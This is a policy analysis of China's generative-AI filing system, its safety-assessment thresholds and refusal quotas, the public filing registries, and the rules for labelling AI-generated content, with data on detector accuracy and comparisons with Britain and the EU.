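The chatbot fails because it is too cautious. It refused 18 questions in the last test, where the limit is 15, so it has to answer at least three more to pass. Its engineers can't simply make it more willing to answer questions in general, because it refused 288 questions in the test above, only three more than the required 285.

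Even then the document does not prohibit the launch. The company has to record that it meets the requirements "partially", give its reasons and describe how it plans to meet the rest. It prepares the report in-house, and at least three people have to sign it: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. Officials decide whether the result is good enough.

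Training data has its own thresholds. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". People must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent of those items must be free of the 31 risks. Software must also check at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be free of the same risks.

A pass mark of 90 percent allows a hundred bad answers in a thousand, which seems lenient for a government so concerned about content. The government probably accepts this partly because the mark applies to the model's raw output, and the company's filters can still catch bad answers before they reach users.

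The 90 percent is an average over all the risks, though, with no minimum for any one of them. A question bank of the minimum size may contain just 50 questions on each "core values" risk. A model could then give a bad answer to every question on four of those risks, 200 out of 2,000, and still be expected to score 90 percent if it answered everything else well. The document also doesn't require a company to keep its test questions out of the model's training. A good score therefore shows less than it seems to, and officials have to use their own tests to catch what it misses.

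A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), keeps the 31 risks and the 90 percent pass mark but omits the three signatures. It moves the sample sizes, the refusal rates and the thresholds for manual and automated checks of training data to an appendix "for reference". The test questions now have to cover every language and medium that a service supports. Companies must also check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

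Pi and colleagues describe the standard as a de facto benchmark for large-model filing, and the standard's introduction states that it supports filing and registration. Neither document sets a pass mark for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

### Products that use someone else's model

Many companies connect their product to a larger company's model rather than train one. If that model has already completed large-model filing, the product can go through application registration instead. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company then does not have to submit a security assessment report, and it receives a "launch number" in place of a filing number.

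The fullest description in English is Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. It comes from AppInChina, a firm that sells help with these procedures and so has an interest in making them sound difficult. According to Sabio, the local or provincial cyberspace office does most of the review. There is no uniform national list of documents, but a typical application includes test questions with results, content controls and a working test account. By the end of June 2026, 598 products had completed this route and 988 services had completed the full review.

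The main condition is that the company doesn't change the model, though it can write its own prompts and design its own interface. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data), merging two models, or independently running an open-source one is likely to require large-model filing. It is less clear whether a product needs this filing if it looks up documents and passes them to an unchanged model, and Sabio advises companies to ask their local office.

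A hospital that connects a patient helpline to a filed chatbot would therefore probably need only application registration. If the hospital instead downloaded an open model and trained it on its own leaflets, it would probably face the full review, even if the two helplines gave similar answers. The level of review depends on who controls or has changed the model, not on its capability or number of users.

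TC260-003 supported this arrangement by requiring any company that builds on another company's foundation model to use one that had completed filing. The 2025 standard has no such clause. According to Sabio, application registration still requires a filed model, so an app that calls an unfiled foreign model cannot use that route.

### Registration or licence?

Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy have described the system in nearly opposite terms. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that, according to lawyers, many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had come to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until a model's safety and security satisfied them. Bit Wise quotes both and explains that the difference matters because the state intervenes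 little under simple registration, while licensing lets it decide which models go online.

The written rules support Zhang's view. Article 17 of the Interim Measures does not mention approval. Under Article 23, providers must obtain a permit where a law or a State Council regulation requires one, so the measures do not create a permit requirement of their own.

The interviews with lawyers support Sheehan's account, at least for chatbots and image generators open to the public. Officials can use these models before launch and keep them offline until the company has changed them. Zhang's description fits algorithm filing much better. It may also have been true of large-model filing in some places, since some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices only passed documents on to Beijing, though others said the offices ran their own tests. Bit Wise warns that procedures differed between companies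 and could change within three months.

Pi and colleagues go further than Sheehan and call the system "pre-market approval". Their findings support that name for large-model filing, which involves a substantive review with repeated consultation and testing. But they use it for algorithm filing too, where they find only a procedural check. They also say that launching without a filing number is illegal, which is too broad because the written rules for algorithm filing still allow companies to file after launch.

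Their study is also weaker evidence about practice, because they worked from public documents and, as they acknowledge, could not observe how officials verify companies' submissions. The lawyers had seen the process firsthand, but Bit Wise does not name them or give their number, and their accounts conflicted on some points.

On balance, large-model filing is effectively a licence, but it lacks some of the usual safeguards, such as a formal refusal that the applicant can challenge. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company whose model does not pass adjusts it and tries again. This process can take a long time. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so nobody outside the government can count the models that have not passed or learn what was wrong with them.

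### Can the CAC keep up?

Doubts about the CAC's expertise predate its review of large models. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials with metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan and Du still expected the registry to be useful, because the agency would learn from it what it didn't know and have a structure for demanding more information. Large-model filing is one such demand, but it also requires more of the officials. Pi and colleagues are unsure whether the authorities can fully verify the detailed material companies now send them.

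In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was also struggling to keep up with the number of filings and was considering classifying models by risk, so that only high-risk models would need the full review. The agency had already relaxed its security assessments of data exports that spring, partly because it could not process all the applications. In August 2024 its director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" large-model filing, reduce companies' costs and improve the standards for classifying and grading.

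Application registration relieves some of the pressure by leaving most of the work to local offices. Even so, completed large-model filings rose from 190 in August 2024 to 988 in June 2026, or about 35 a month, not counting resubmissions after a failed review. Under the Guangzhou procedure, both a provincial office and the CAC examine each filing.

Local governments also have reasons to encourage filing. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each algorithm they register. This subsidy increases algorithm filings, which are easier to process, but the same agency runs both systems.

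After a model has passed, the company must report within ten working days any changes to the information it filed. The 2025 standard also requires a new safety assessment for important updates to the model itself, but the company can carry it out in-house.

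## What do the filings reveal, and what do they miss?

The CAC publishes the names of the algorithms and services that complete its filing procedures, and researchers have turned those lists into datasets with thousands of entries. The datasets give a good picture of which companies offer generative AI in China, where they are based and what they sell. They contain almost nothing about how capable or safe any model is, and they leave out services whose providers should have filed but didn't.

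### Two lists that count different things

The older list, the algorithm registry, covers recommendation and deep synthesis algorithms. The CAC releases the deep synthesis entries in batches and had released the fourteenth by November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published fifth CAC domestic deep synthesis service algorithm filing list*. The newer list covers services that have completed large-model filing. Alongside it, the CAC reports a running total of application registrations.

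One product can appear on both lists, and it can appear twice in the registry if its developer files as both service provider and technical supporter. The total number of records across the lists is therefore higher than the number of products.

Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 filings at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later. The mid-2026 figures come from two news reports of notices by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 988 filings by 30 June, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 124 more for July and August. The most recent count, in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 large-model filings and 955 application registrations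 by 31 October 2026.

| Date | Large-model filings | Application registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 (calculated) |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In *China's AI rules decide launch dates. Europe's will too*, Collin Hogue-Spears attributes the April figure of 868 filings to a June 2026 CAC update, but the CAC had released the underlying numbers by 13 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records 48 new filings for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert records 72 more in the May notice. Together with the 748 filings from the end of 2025, these total 868.

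Companies completed about 20 large-model filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Application registrations have recently grown even faster, with 357 from July to October 2026, compared with 257 large-model filings. More companies may be building on other firms' models, or more may have learned that registration is easier than filing.

In 2026, each total equals the previous one plus the new filings. Some services on the list have probably closed in such a crowded market, so the CAC probably doesn't deduct closures. The 1,245 is therefore best read as the number of filings ever completed, and the number of services still running is probably lower.

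### Who files

Three studies have analysed the entries, each with a different selection. Pi and colleagues found 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations in the algorithm registry as of November 2025. Zilan Qian's *China's AI Landscape* uses more than 6,000 records up to the same month, drawn from the deep synthesis entries and the list of generative AI services, and leaves out recommendation algorithms. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, by the research consultancy Trivium China, uses the same two sources as Qian, but only up to April 2025. Its 3,739 records cover 3,234 deep synthesis algorithms and 505 generative AI services.

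The count of 505 must include application registrations, because two months later, at the end of June 2025, the CAC had counted only 439 large-model filings, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

The totals from Pi and colleagues and from Qian are similar but cover different things. Roughly 5,100 of the entries Pi and colleagues counted, about 88 percent, were for generative AI. Adding the CAC's 1,183 large-model filings and application registrations as of the end of 2025 gives about 6,300 records. That is close to Qian's figure, so the two studies seem compatible.

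Qian's data on generative AI services builds partly on Trivium's, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. Qian warns that the data is not perfectly clean. Trivium checked only samples of its own classifications, and some of its figures don't add up. For example, it lists 41, 38 and 6 entries for China's three state telecoms companies, which sum to 85, but gives their total as 75.

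Generative AI quickly came to dominate the algorithm registry. Pi and colleagues found few entries in 2022, when the registry covered only recommendation algorithms, then a surge from mid-2023, almost all of it generative AI. By November 2025, 67 percent of all entries were for generative services offered to users, and another 20 percent were for technical supporters.

Pi and colleagues also found that 76 percent of the organisations had a single entry, and concluded that most participants were small. That is probably true, but the figure makes small participants look more common than they are because large groups file through subsidiaries. Trivium attributed 66 records to Alibaba and its affiliates, more than to any other group. These included a chatbot for its shopping site Tmall, a tool that writes up meetings for its office app DingTalk, and a helper for restaurants on its delivery service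 Ele.me. In the later study by Pi and colleagues, Tencent led with 33 entries and Alibaba was not among the five largest filers, probably because they counted each subsidiary separately. Some of their small participants may therefore belong to Alibaba.

Both Qian and Trivium found that private companies did most of the filing. Trivium put the share with ties to the state at about 22 percent, using a broad definition that includes firms in which a state fund holds a minority stake. Here too, the counts depend on the unit used. Qian counted three models from China Mobile, a telecoms company, while Trivium counted 41 entries. Qian's figure seems to cover only models the company developed, and Trivium's covers every tool it registered.

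Trivium's data included only 13 foreign multinationals, whose 19 entries made up 0.5 percent of the total. Most of these entries were for customer service or features of existing products. IKEA, for example, had registered a shopping assistant. In July 2026, after Trivium's count, the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence (Zhang, 2026, *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*).

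### What they build, and where

The published descriptions are short, so analysis by sector depends heavily on who sorts the entries. Trivium had DeepSeek's model assign each entry to a single category and then reviewed 500 of the results. It found 1,114 multimedia tools and 939 general-purpose ones, together just over half the total. Education (222) and health (203) were the largest specific sectors.

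Trivium's multimedia category included face-swap apps and voice changers along with serious image and video models, and a face-swap app may simply call another company's model. This weakens Trivium's conclusion that Chinese companies were competing mainly over core technology. Only 1,104 of the entries, from about 650 companies, were for tools offered to other businesses, which gives a better idea of how many companies were doing advanced work. Even that is an upper estimate, because Trivium suspected that many of the products called "large models" were lightly adapted copies of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

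Qian looked more closely at the leading developers and found that most were building for particular markets. Alibaba concentrated on shopping and Tencent on entertainment, and all four of the biggest technology companies offered virtual humans, which can host live sales broadcasts. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had built general-purpose text models, were in the minority. Qian treats this as evidence against a centrally directed Chinese race towards human-level AI. The filings show that companies pursued many different products, but they are poor evidence about a race at the frontier. They don't record how much money or computing power went into each model, and a company needs only one filing to be in such a race.

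The geographic pattern is clearer. In Trivium's data, Beijing had 1,060 entries, Guangdong 735 and Shanghai 616, and the top five provinces and cities had almost 80 percent of the total. Qian found a similar concentration. Recent local counts of large-model filings fit the pattern. Beijing Daily's *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports 319 in Beijing by 24 September 2026, and Jiemian News' *上海市新增17款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports 205 in Shanghai by 9 September. These places have most of the talent and technology companies, but many of their governments also pay companies to file. Qian therefore advises against using the number of filings to measure innovation.

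### DeepSeek's missing versions

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and surprised much of the world with its quality. The company had first appeared in the algorithm registry in June 2024. Pi and colleagues found two DeepSeek entries there, while Trivium, which combined the registry with the newer list, found three. Anyone who read the June 2024 batch would have learned that DeepSeek existed and had filed an algorithm, but not that R1 was coming.

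The public record also changed little when R1 arrived. Qian explains that both lists track families of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry, as do the V3.1 and V3.2 models that followed later in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi models are also grouped by family. The algorithm registry was supposed to capture updates, but Qian found that only a few developers had refiled for them, all between 2022 and 2023. New filings from the leading developers slowed in 2025, even as those companies released one new version after another.

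A later version may be able to do things that the version officials tested could not, but the entry looks the same for both. For someone worried about dangerous capabilities, this is the most serious gap in the public record.

The CAC may know more than it publishes, because companies must report changes to their filings, but the public lists don't show how often they do. The CAC can publish changes, and its November 2026 notice records that one service's filing changed in September or October. On 9 November, Apple Intelligence's filing was extended to tablets and laptops, according to a headline linked in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). From this the public can learn which devices the service runs on, but not whether the model behind it has changed.

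Dates are also unreliable because an entry appears some months after the company applies, so a surge in the lists reflects companies' earlier decisions. Qian saw a rise in products built on existing models about three months after R1's release, and in newly developed models after about six. Both rises fit the usual review times and a rush to use or compete with DeepSeek, but the timing alone doesn't prove that R1 caused them.

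### Systems that never appear

Some systems are missing from the filings because the Interim Measures exempt AI that isn't offered to the public in China. Qian lists the main omissions as companies' internal tools, military and other non-public research, and services that Chinese companies run only abroad. The data also leaves out products made for a single business customer.

Models that haven't passed the review are also missing, so an outsider can't calculate a pass rate or distinguish a company that never applied from one whose model has been under review for a year.

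### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Officials receive far more detail about each algorithm than the public does. The public entries list only the algorithm's name, owner, category and purpose, the product that uses it and a filing number, which sometimes makes the whole system seem superficial.

Britain's register of algorithms in government takes nearly the opposite approach. Departments fill in a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the government publishes their answers in a searchable online collection. The table compares the two systems, using findings from Pi and colleagues.

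| | What Chinese regulators see | What the Chinese public sees | What the British public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Algorithms and AI services offered to the public, mostly by companies | The same, once the filing is complete | Tools used by central government and some other public bodies |
| Purpose and owner | Yes | Yes, briefly | Yes, with the reasons for using the tool |
| Training data and model design | Yes | No | Yes, in the department's own description |
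| Risks and precautions | Yes | No | Yes, though some records are incomplete |
| Evidence of performance | Test materials for large models | No | Figures from the department |
| Official review before use | Tests for large models, a check of the documents for other algorithms | Only the resulting number | None |

The British register began as a voluntary scheme in November 2021 and had fewer than ten entries in 2022. It became compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, and the total rose to about eighty by 2025. A department that doesn't register a tool can still use it and faces no formal penalty. Nobody outside a department checks its entries. A House of Lords committee had argued in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews and a penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

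One British entry shows the value of publishing more and the weakness of leaving it unchecked. In 2022, the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces registered a tool meant to help officers judge the risk of further domestic abuse. The entry describes the tool's data and lists 46 risk factors, so a critic could examine whether those factors were fair. The forces also promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. As of 2025, they had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry, and Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the project was on hold.

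The comparison has limits, because a government can disclose its own tools without exposing a private company's trade secrets. But even for private products, the CAC could publish a summary of its test results or a list of the versions it has reviewed. British ministers could require an outside check before a department uses a risky tool.

The Chinese lists have at least become easier to use. Pi and colleagues had to compile their data from Word documents because the CAC offered no way to search the entries. On 9 November 2026, the agency opened a single online system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, and closed the old algorithm registry site. In its notice, the CAC promised that the public will be able to look up filings there, but it did not promise any new details about the models.

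### How many companies comply?

The lists are good evidence about particular services. Trivium found at least one entry for every major Chinese technology company, as expected, since regulators already watch these firms closely. The algorithm registry includes 3,787 organisations, so filing has spread well beyond those firms. Anyone can check an individual app, because the CAC requires live services to display the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number. A missing number is weaker evidence than a displayed one, because the service may be exempt or may have filed without displaying it.

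Calculating a compliance rate requires the number of services that should have filed, which nobody has published. If 1,400 services were required to complete large-model filing, 1,245 filings would mean that 89 percent had complied, but if 5,000 were, the rate would be only 25 percent. Both totals are invented, and the published data can't rule out either.

Comparing the number of filings with the number of models does not give a compliance rate. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reports that China had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, while the CAC had counted 439 large-model filings by the end of June, or 29 percent of that total. But the 1,509 may include several versions of one model, models for business customers and models that anyone can download, while one filing can cover a whole family. Some of the 439 services may also run on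 adapted versions of another company's model.

Enforcement figures give only a rough idea of how much the filings miss. Hogue-Spears reports that a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and services by 6 July 2026, about nine times the number of filings and application registrations completed by then. This suggests that much of the market is missing from the lists. But the total doesn't separate missing filings from other violations, and it may include small tools that never had to file.

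The growth in filings is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that more companies are obeying the rules, that more services exist, that officials are working faster, or that local subsidies are attracting applications. A researcher could learn more by checking a random sample of AI products from Chinese app stores against the lists. The hardest part would be deciding which products had to file, since the rules define "public opinion properties" loosely.

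## Was AI-generated content actually labelled?

AI services in China generally label what they generate for the public, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it still carries a label when people see it. Anyone can count filings from the CAC's lists, but to count missing labels, a researcher would have to identify the AI-generated posts among the millions uploaded each day, which is hard without labels.

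The fullest account is *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an Oxford China Policy Lab study by Zilan Qian, who also analysed the filings. It draws on product descriptions, users' complaints and informal checks of platforms about ten months after the Labelling Measures took effect. This evidence is enough to show where labels are missing, but not how often.

### Why the 2022 rules needed a standard

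The Deep Synthesis Provisions already required a visible label on potentially misleading content and a technical mark on all synthetic content, but they let companies decide what both should look like. Convincing fakes kept spreading. In October 2024, videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. Three months later, after an earthquake in Tibet, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble circulated widely. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes both cases in *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

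The CAC and three other agencies issued the Labelling Measures on 7 March 2025. The measures assign duties to AI services, platforms, app stores and users. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, supplies the technical details. Companies had about six months to prepare before both took effect on 1 September.

Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the standard and remarks that such a document can matter more to a company's compliance staff than the law itself. Its requirements for visible labels are certainly concrete:

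| Content | Form of the label | Position and size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a superscript "AI" | At the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between |
| Images | Words | At an edge or corner, with letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" | At the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between |
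| Video | Words | At an edge or corner of the opening frame, with letters of the same minimum height, for at least two seconds |
| Virtual scenes | Words | At an edge or corner of the opening frame, with letters of the same minimum height |
| Chatbots and other interfaces | Words that stay on the screen | Near the content, or at the top, at the bottom or in the background |

Text labels must mention AI and state that the content is "generated" or "synthesised". On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the letters must be at least 54 pixels high, which an inspector can easily check. But the standard requires this label only at the start of a video, so a ten-minute video can comply with a label that disappears after two seconds.

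The measures keep the 2022 condition about confusing the public, and an appendix to the standard lists text-to-image, text-to-video and music tools among the services that may mislead people. Although the appendix is not binding, the provider of an ordinary image generator would now struggle to claim that the condition doesn't apply.

### The record inside the file

Every generated file must also carry a metadata label, whether or not the content could fool anyone. The standard calls this label "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It identifies the company that generated the content and the platform that distributed it, and includes the number each assigned to the item. Two spare fields can hold security information, such as a code that helps reveal tampering.

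The measures encourage but do not require providers to add a digital watermark, a hidden signal in the picture or sound itself. In the official explanation that Geopolitechs translated, the CAC said it did not require watermarks because of their technical difficulty and cost. Keeping them optional made compliance cheaper, but it left the system dependent on metadata, which is easily lost.

Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata label. Article 6 of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) divides AI content into three classes according to the evidence the platform has. The platform then puts a notice beside the post and records the class in the file.

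| Class | What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Metadata value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| Declared | No metadata label, but the user declares the use of AI | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Suspected | No metadata label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

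If a video has lost its metadata and the uploader doesn't declare it as AI-generated, the platform classes it only as suspected AI content, even if "AI-generated" is written across its opening frame.

### From the model to the viewer

Suppose a tea seller uses an app to generate a short video of a delighted customer who doesn't exist. The app company licenses its video model from another firm.

It may be unclear from the start which company should label the video. Under the 2022 provisions, a technical supporter has no duty to label. But the standard defines a provider as anyone who offers generation services to the public, "including through programmable interfaces". If the model firm sells access to anyone who signs up, it and the app company could both count as providers, even though a file should contain only one metadata label. If the model firm deals only with other businesses, the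 duty more clearly falls on the app company.

The app adds both labels, and the downloaded file must contain them. But the seller can ask for a copy without the visible label. Article 9 of the measures allows the app company to supply one if its user agreement makes her responsible for labelling the video and the company keeps a record for at least six months. The metadata must stay in the file, and she must still declare the use of AI when she posts the video.

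The metadata may not last until then. Ordinary handling of a file can accidentally erase it, and OCPL found that people who want to remove labels have plenty of tools and paid services. Article 10 of the measures bans anyone from supplying tools or services for "malicious" removal, which the 2022 provisions did not explicitly do. The article doesn't make accidental loss an offence.

If the metadata is gone and the seller doesn't declare the video, the platform must rely on any visible label, its detection software and its human reviewers. If all of these fail, viewers see no warning, even though the app company may have done everything the rules required. If the platform catches the video, it adds a notice and a new metadata record with its own name and the value 3, but it may still not know which company's tool made the video. The label can be lost again if someone saves the clip and posts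 it elsewhere.

### How providers complied

When the rules took effect, large companies announced how they and their users would comply. The law firm Linklaters lists Tencent, Weibo, DeepSeek, the video app Douyin and the social network Rednote (Xiaohongshu) among them. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) says that Zhipu AI's chatbot Qingyan displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to text that users copied. These details about Qingyan come from a summary on Caixin's page that itself carries an AI label.

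OCPL found three approaches in practice, and its examples all come from ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok:

- Dramart, a service for making short AI videos, offers output without a visible watermark and explains the legal requirements to the user. OCPL regards this as straightforward compliance.
- Dreamina, an image and video generator, puts visible watermarks on free users' content and sells watermark-free output as part of a premium subscription.
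- Seedance 2.0, a video service for users overseas, leaves out the visible watermark by default.

Charging for unlabelled content can be legal, because Article 9 doesn't mention price. The paid tier turns an exception, which the CAC justified by practical needs, into a product. People with a commercial reason to hide a label are probably among those most willing to pay. OCPL acknowledges that how much companies earn this way is speculative.

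Overseas services can omit the label because the rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* pointed out this limit when the measures were in draft. But people in China can reach Seedance through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and then post what they generate on a Chinese platform.

ByteDance chose a different approach for each of the three products, depending on the product's market and source of income. This suggests that a company's general attitude to the law explains little, though three products from one company can't show how common each approach is.

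App stores must also ask whether an app generates content and review its labelling materials. In a July 2026 statement on its campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC reported that Huawei had added a special review of filings and labels to its app store. The CAC also listed poor labelling among the campaign's targets, ten months after the measures took effect.

### Missed videos and wrongly flagged artists

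In February 2026, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI-generated videos on Rednote. In early June, Qian still found many on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. Neither researcher reported a sampling method or a count, so these informal observations show that unlabelled videos were easy to find, but not what share of AI-generated videos lacked labels. The researchers would also have missed any unlabelled videos too convincing to recognise as AI-generated.

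The companies' own figures don't show how much AI-generated content was labelled. Rednote reported that from January to April 2026 it handled more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including more than 800,000 AI-operated accounts and nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts. Rednote receives over nine million posts a day, or about a billion in four months, so the fake posts it caught were roughly 0.015 percent of the total. That could mean fakes were rare or that Rednote missed most of them. In a statement for the measures' first anniversary, Douyin reported steady progress and said it encouraged creators to declare their use of AI.

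Platforms have since put more pressure on uploaders to declare AI-generated videos. According to a 中金在线 commentary, *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), the major short-video platforms introduced a compulsory label for these videos on 14 June 2026. This makes uploaders less likely to forget the declaration, but they can still lie about whether a video is AI-generated.

Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. OCPL reports many complaints from Rednote and Weibo users whose own writing was marked this way, often because it followed a popular template. Digital artists have had the same trouble, and some now livestream themselves at work to prove that they made their pictures. Platforms may also restrict a post's reach, remove it or limit the account if they think the user has hidden the use of AI. One user sued a platform over such a decision, and the Beijing Internet Court has disclosed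 details of the case, according to 上游新闻's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026).

The three classes could limit this harm. Zhang Jiyu, a legal scholar at Renmin University, argued in 环球网's *@内容创作者 明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份”* that platforms should deal more strictly with confirmed AI content, avoid severe penalties for suspected content, and give users an easy way to object. The measures don't require an appeals process, and platforms elsewhere rarely offer one. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of 40 social media platforms, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let users appeal when the platform mislabels human work as AI-generated.

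Some AI-generated content deceives people even when it is labelled. In the autumn of 2026, short-video accounts showed AI-generated boys, all called "Xiaohai", tearfully describing their poverty and selling goods. Older viewers bought the goods, and some travelled by train to visit a boy who didn't exist. The accounts had carried the required label, according to a Workers' Daily commentary, *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (Zhang, 2026). The commentary blames small lettering and viewers' not knowing what "AI-generated" means, and argues that the label made the fraud seem legitimate. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a platform could label every video correctly and still fail to protect the people most at risk.

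### How good are the detectors?

Once a file has lost its labels, much depends on detection software. OCPL cites a finding that the accuracy of commercial detectors fell from 91 percent on images made entirely by AI to 55 percent on images that AI had only partly edited. The same figures appear in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026), but for a different comparison. Both of that paper's tests used fake images that AI had only partly edited. The alterations were the same in both, but the second set lacked a technical by-product of editing that the detectors had relied on.

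Nebioglu and colleagues tested two commercial services on 1,000 images each. Hive Moderation's accuracy fell from 91.4 percent in the first test to 54.8 percent in the second, and Sightengine's fell from 92.6 to 55.5 percent. Random guessing would give about 50 percent. In the second test, Hive caught only about 10 percent of the altered images and Sightengine 12 percent, while both wrongly flagged about 1 percent of real photographs or fewer. A platform using either service might therefore receive few complaints and not realise how many altered images it was missing.

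An earlier paper, *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025), gives a similar number for a different measure, the share of edited images detected. Hive recognised 55 of 100 partly edited images in that test, far more than the roughly one in ten it caught in the later one.

OCPL also reports that detectors can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators. The original source of that figure is unclear, but other studies have found similar losses. In *GenImage* (2023), researchers trained eight copies of a detector, each on images from a different generator, and the copies averaged 59 percent accuracy on pictures from Midjourney. *SciFigDetect* (2026) found a larger loss, 69 points, with scientific figures. A detector trained on images from Google's Nano Banana scored 97.6 percent on that generator's figures and 28.4 percent on those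 from an OpenAI model. Scientific figures are an unusual test, however, and the result may not apply to ordinary photographs.

The newest detectors are considerably better than these examples suggest. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) compared methods on 24 sets of images using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on real and fake images. The best existing detector reached 88.0 percent and the paper's own method 93.7 percent. Most detectors were almost perfect on standard tests but did clearly worse on images that platforms had compressed and resized. An earlier study, *TrueFake* (2025), also found that detectors performed worse on images shared on social networks.

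Even a good detector makes many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose a platform receives nine million posts a day, AI generated a tenth of them, and the detector is right 94 percent of the time on both human and AI content. The number of posts comes from Rednote, and the other two figures are invented. The detector would catch 846,000 AI posts and miss 54,000. It would also wrongly flag 486,000 human posts, so more than a third of its warnings would be false. The example shows why platforms need the "suspected" class, and why they may set their detectors to flag less.

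Human reviewers can correct only some of these mistakes. Nebioglu and colleagues tested 153 people, who were 63.8 percent accurate on ordinary AI-edited images and 56.2 percent accurate on the harder set. Professional moderators may do better, but they couldn't look closely at millions of posts a day.

### Europe's law and the voluntary standard

Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of labels on Chinese platforms. The best comparisons come from Western platforms, which follow different rules.

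Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on their output, and people who use AI to make deepfakes to visibly disclose that they have done so. 澎湃新闻 reported in *明查·资讯｜欧盟AI标记过渡期结束，生成内容须留下哪些痕迹？* (2026) that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover a large share of social media users.

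Companies can meet part of this duty with C2PA, a voluntary standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It attaches digitally signed metadata to a file to record where the content came from. OpenAI, Google and other American companies have adopted it.

| | China | European Union | C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Compulsory since September 2025 | Compulsory since August 2026, with a later date for existing systems | Voluntary |
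| Machine-readable mark | Metadata in every generated file | Required, in a form the provider chooses | Signed metadata |
| Visible label | On content from services that may mislead the public | On deepfakes, except in purely personal use | Not part of the standard |
| Platforms' duty | Check metadata, ask users, look for traces and label | No direct duty to label, but the largest platforms must reduce systemic risks, and labels are one suggested measure | None |
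| Minimum detection rate | None | None | None |

Early audits found that platforms often failed to label AI content under the voluntary system. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI content to several large platforms, which labelled just over 30 percent of 516 posts. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (2026) reports a later test of more than 200 images and videos, in which YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 14 percent. Labelling depended heavily on which tool had made the content. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the news media standards body IPTC, notes that YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

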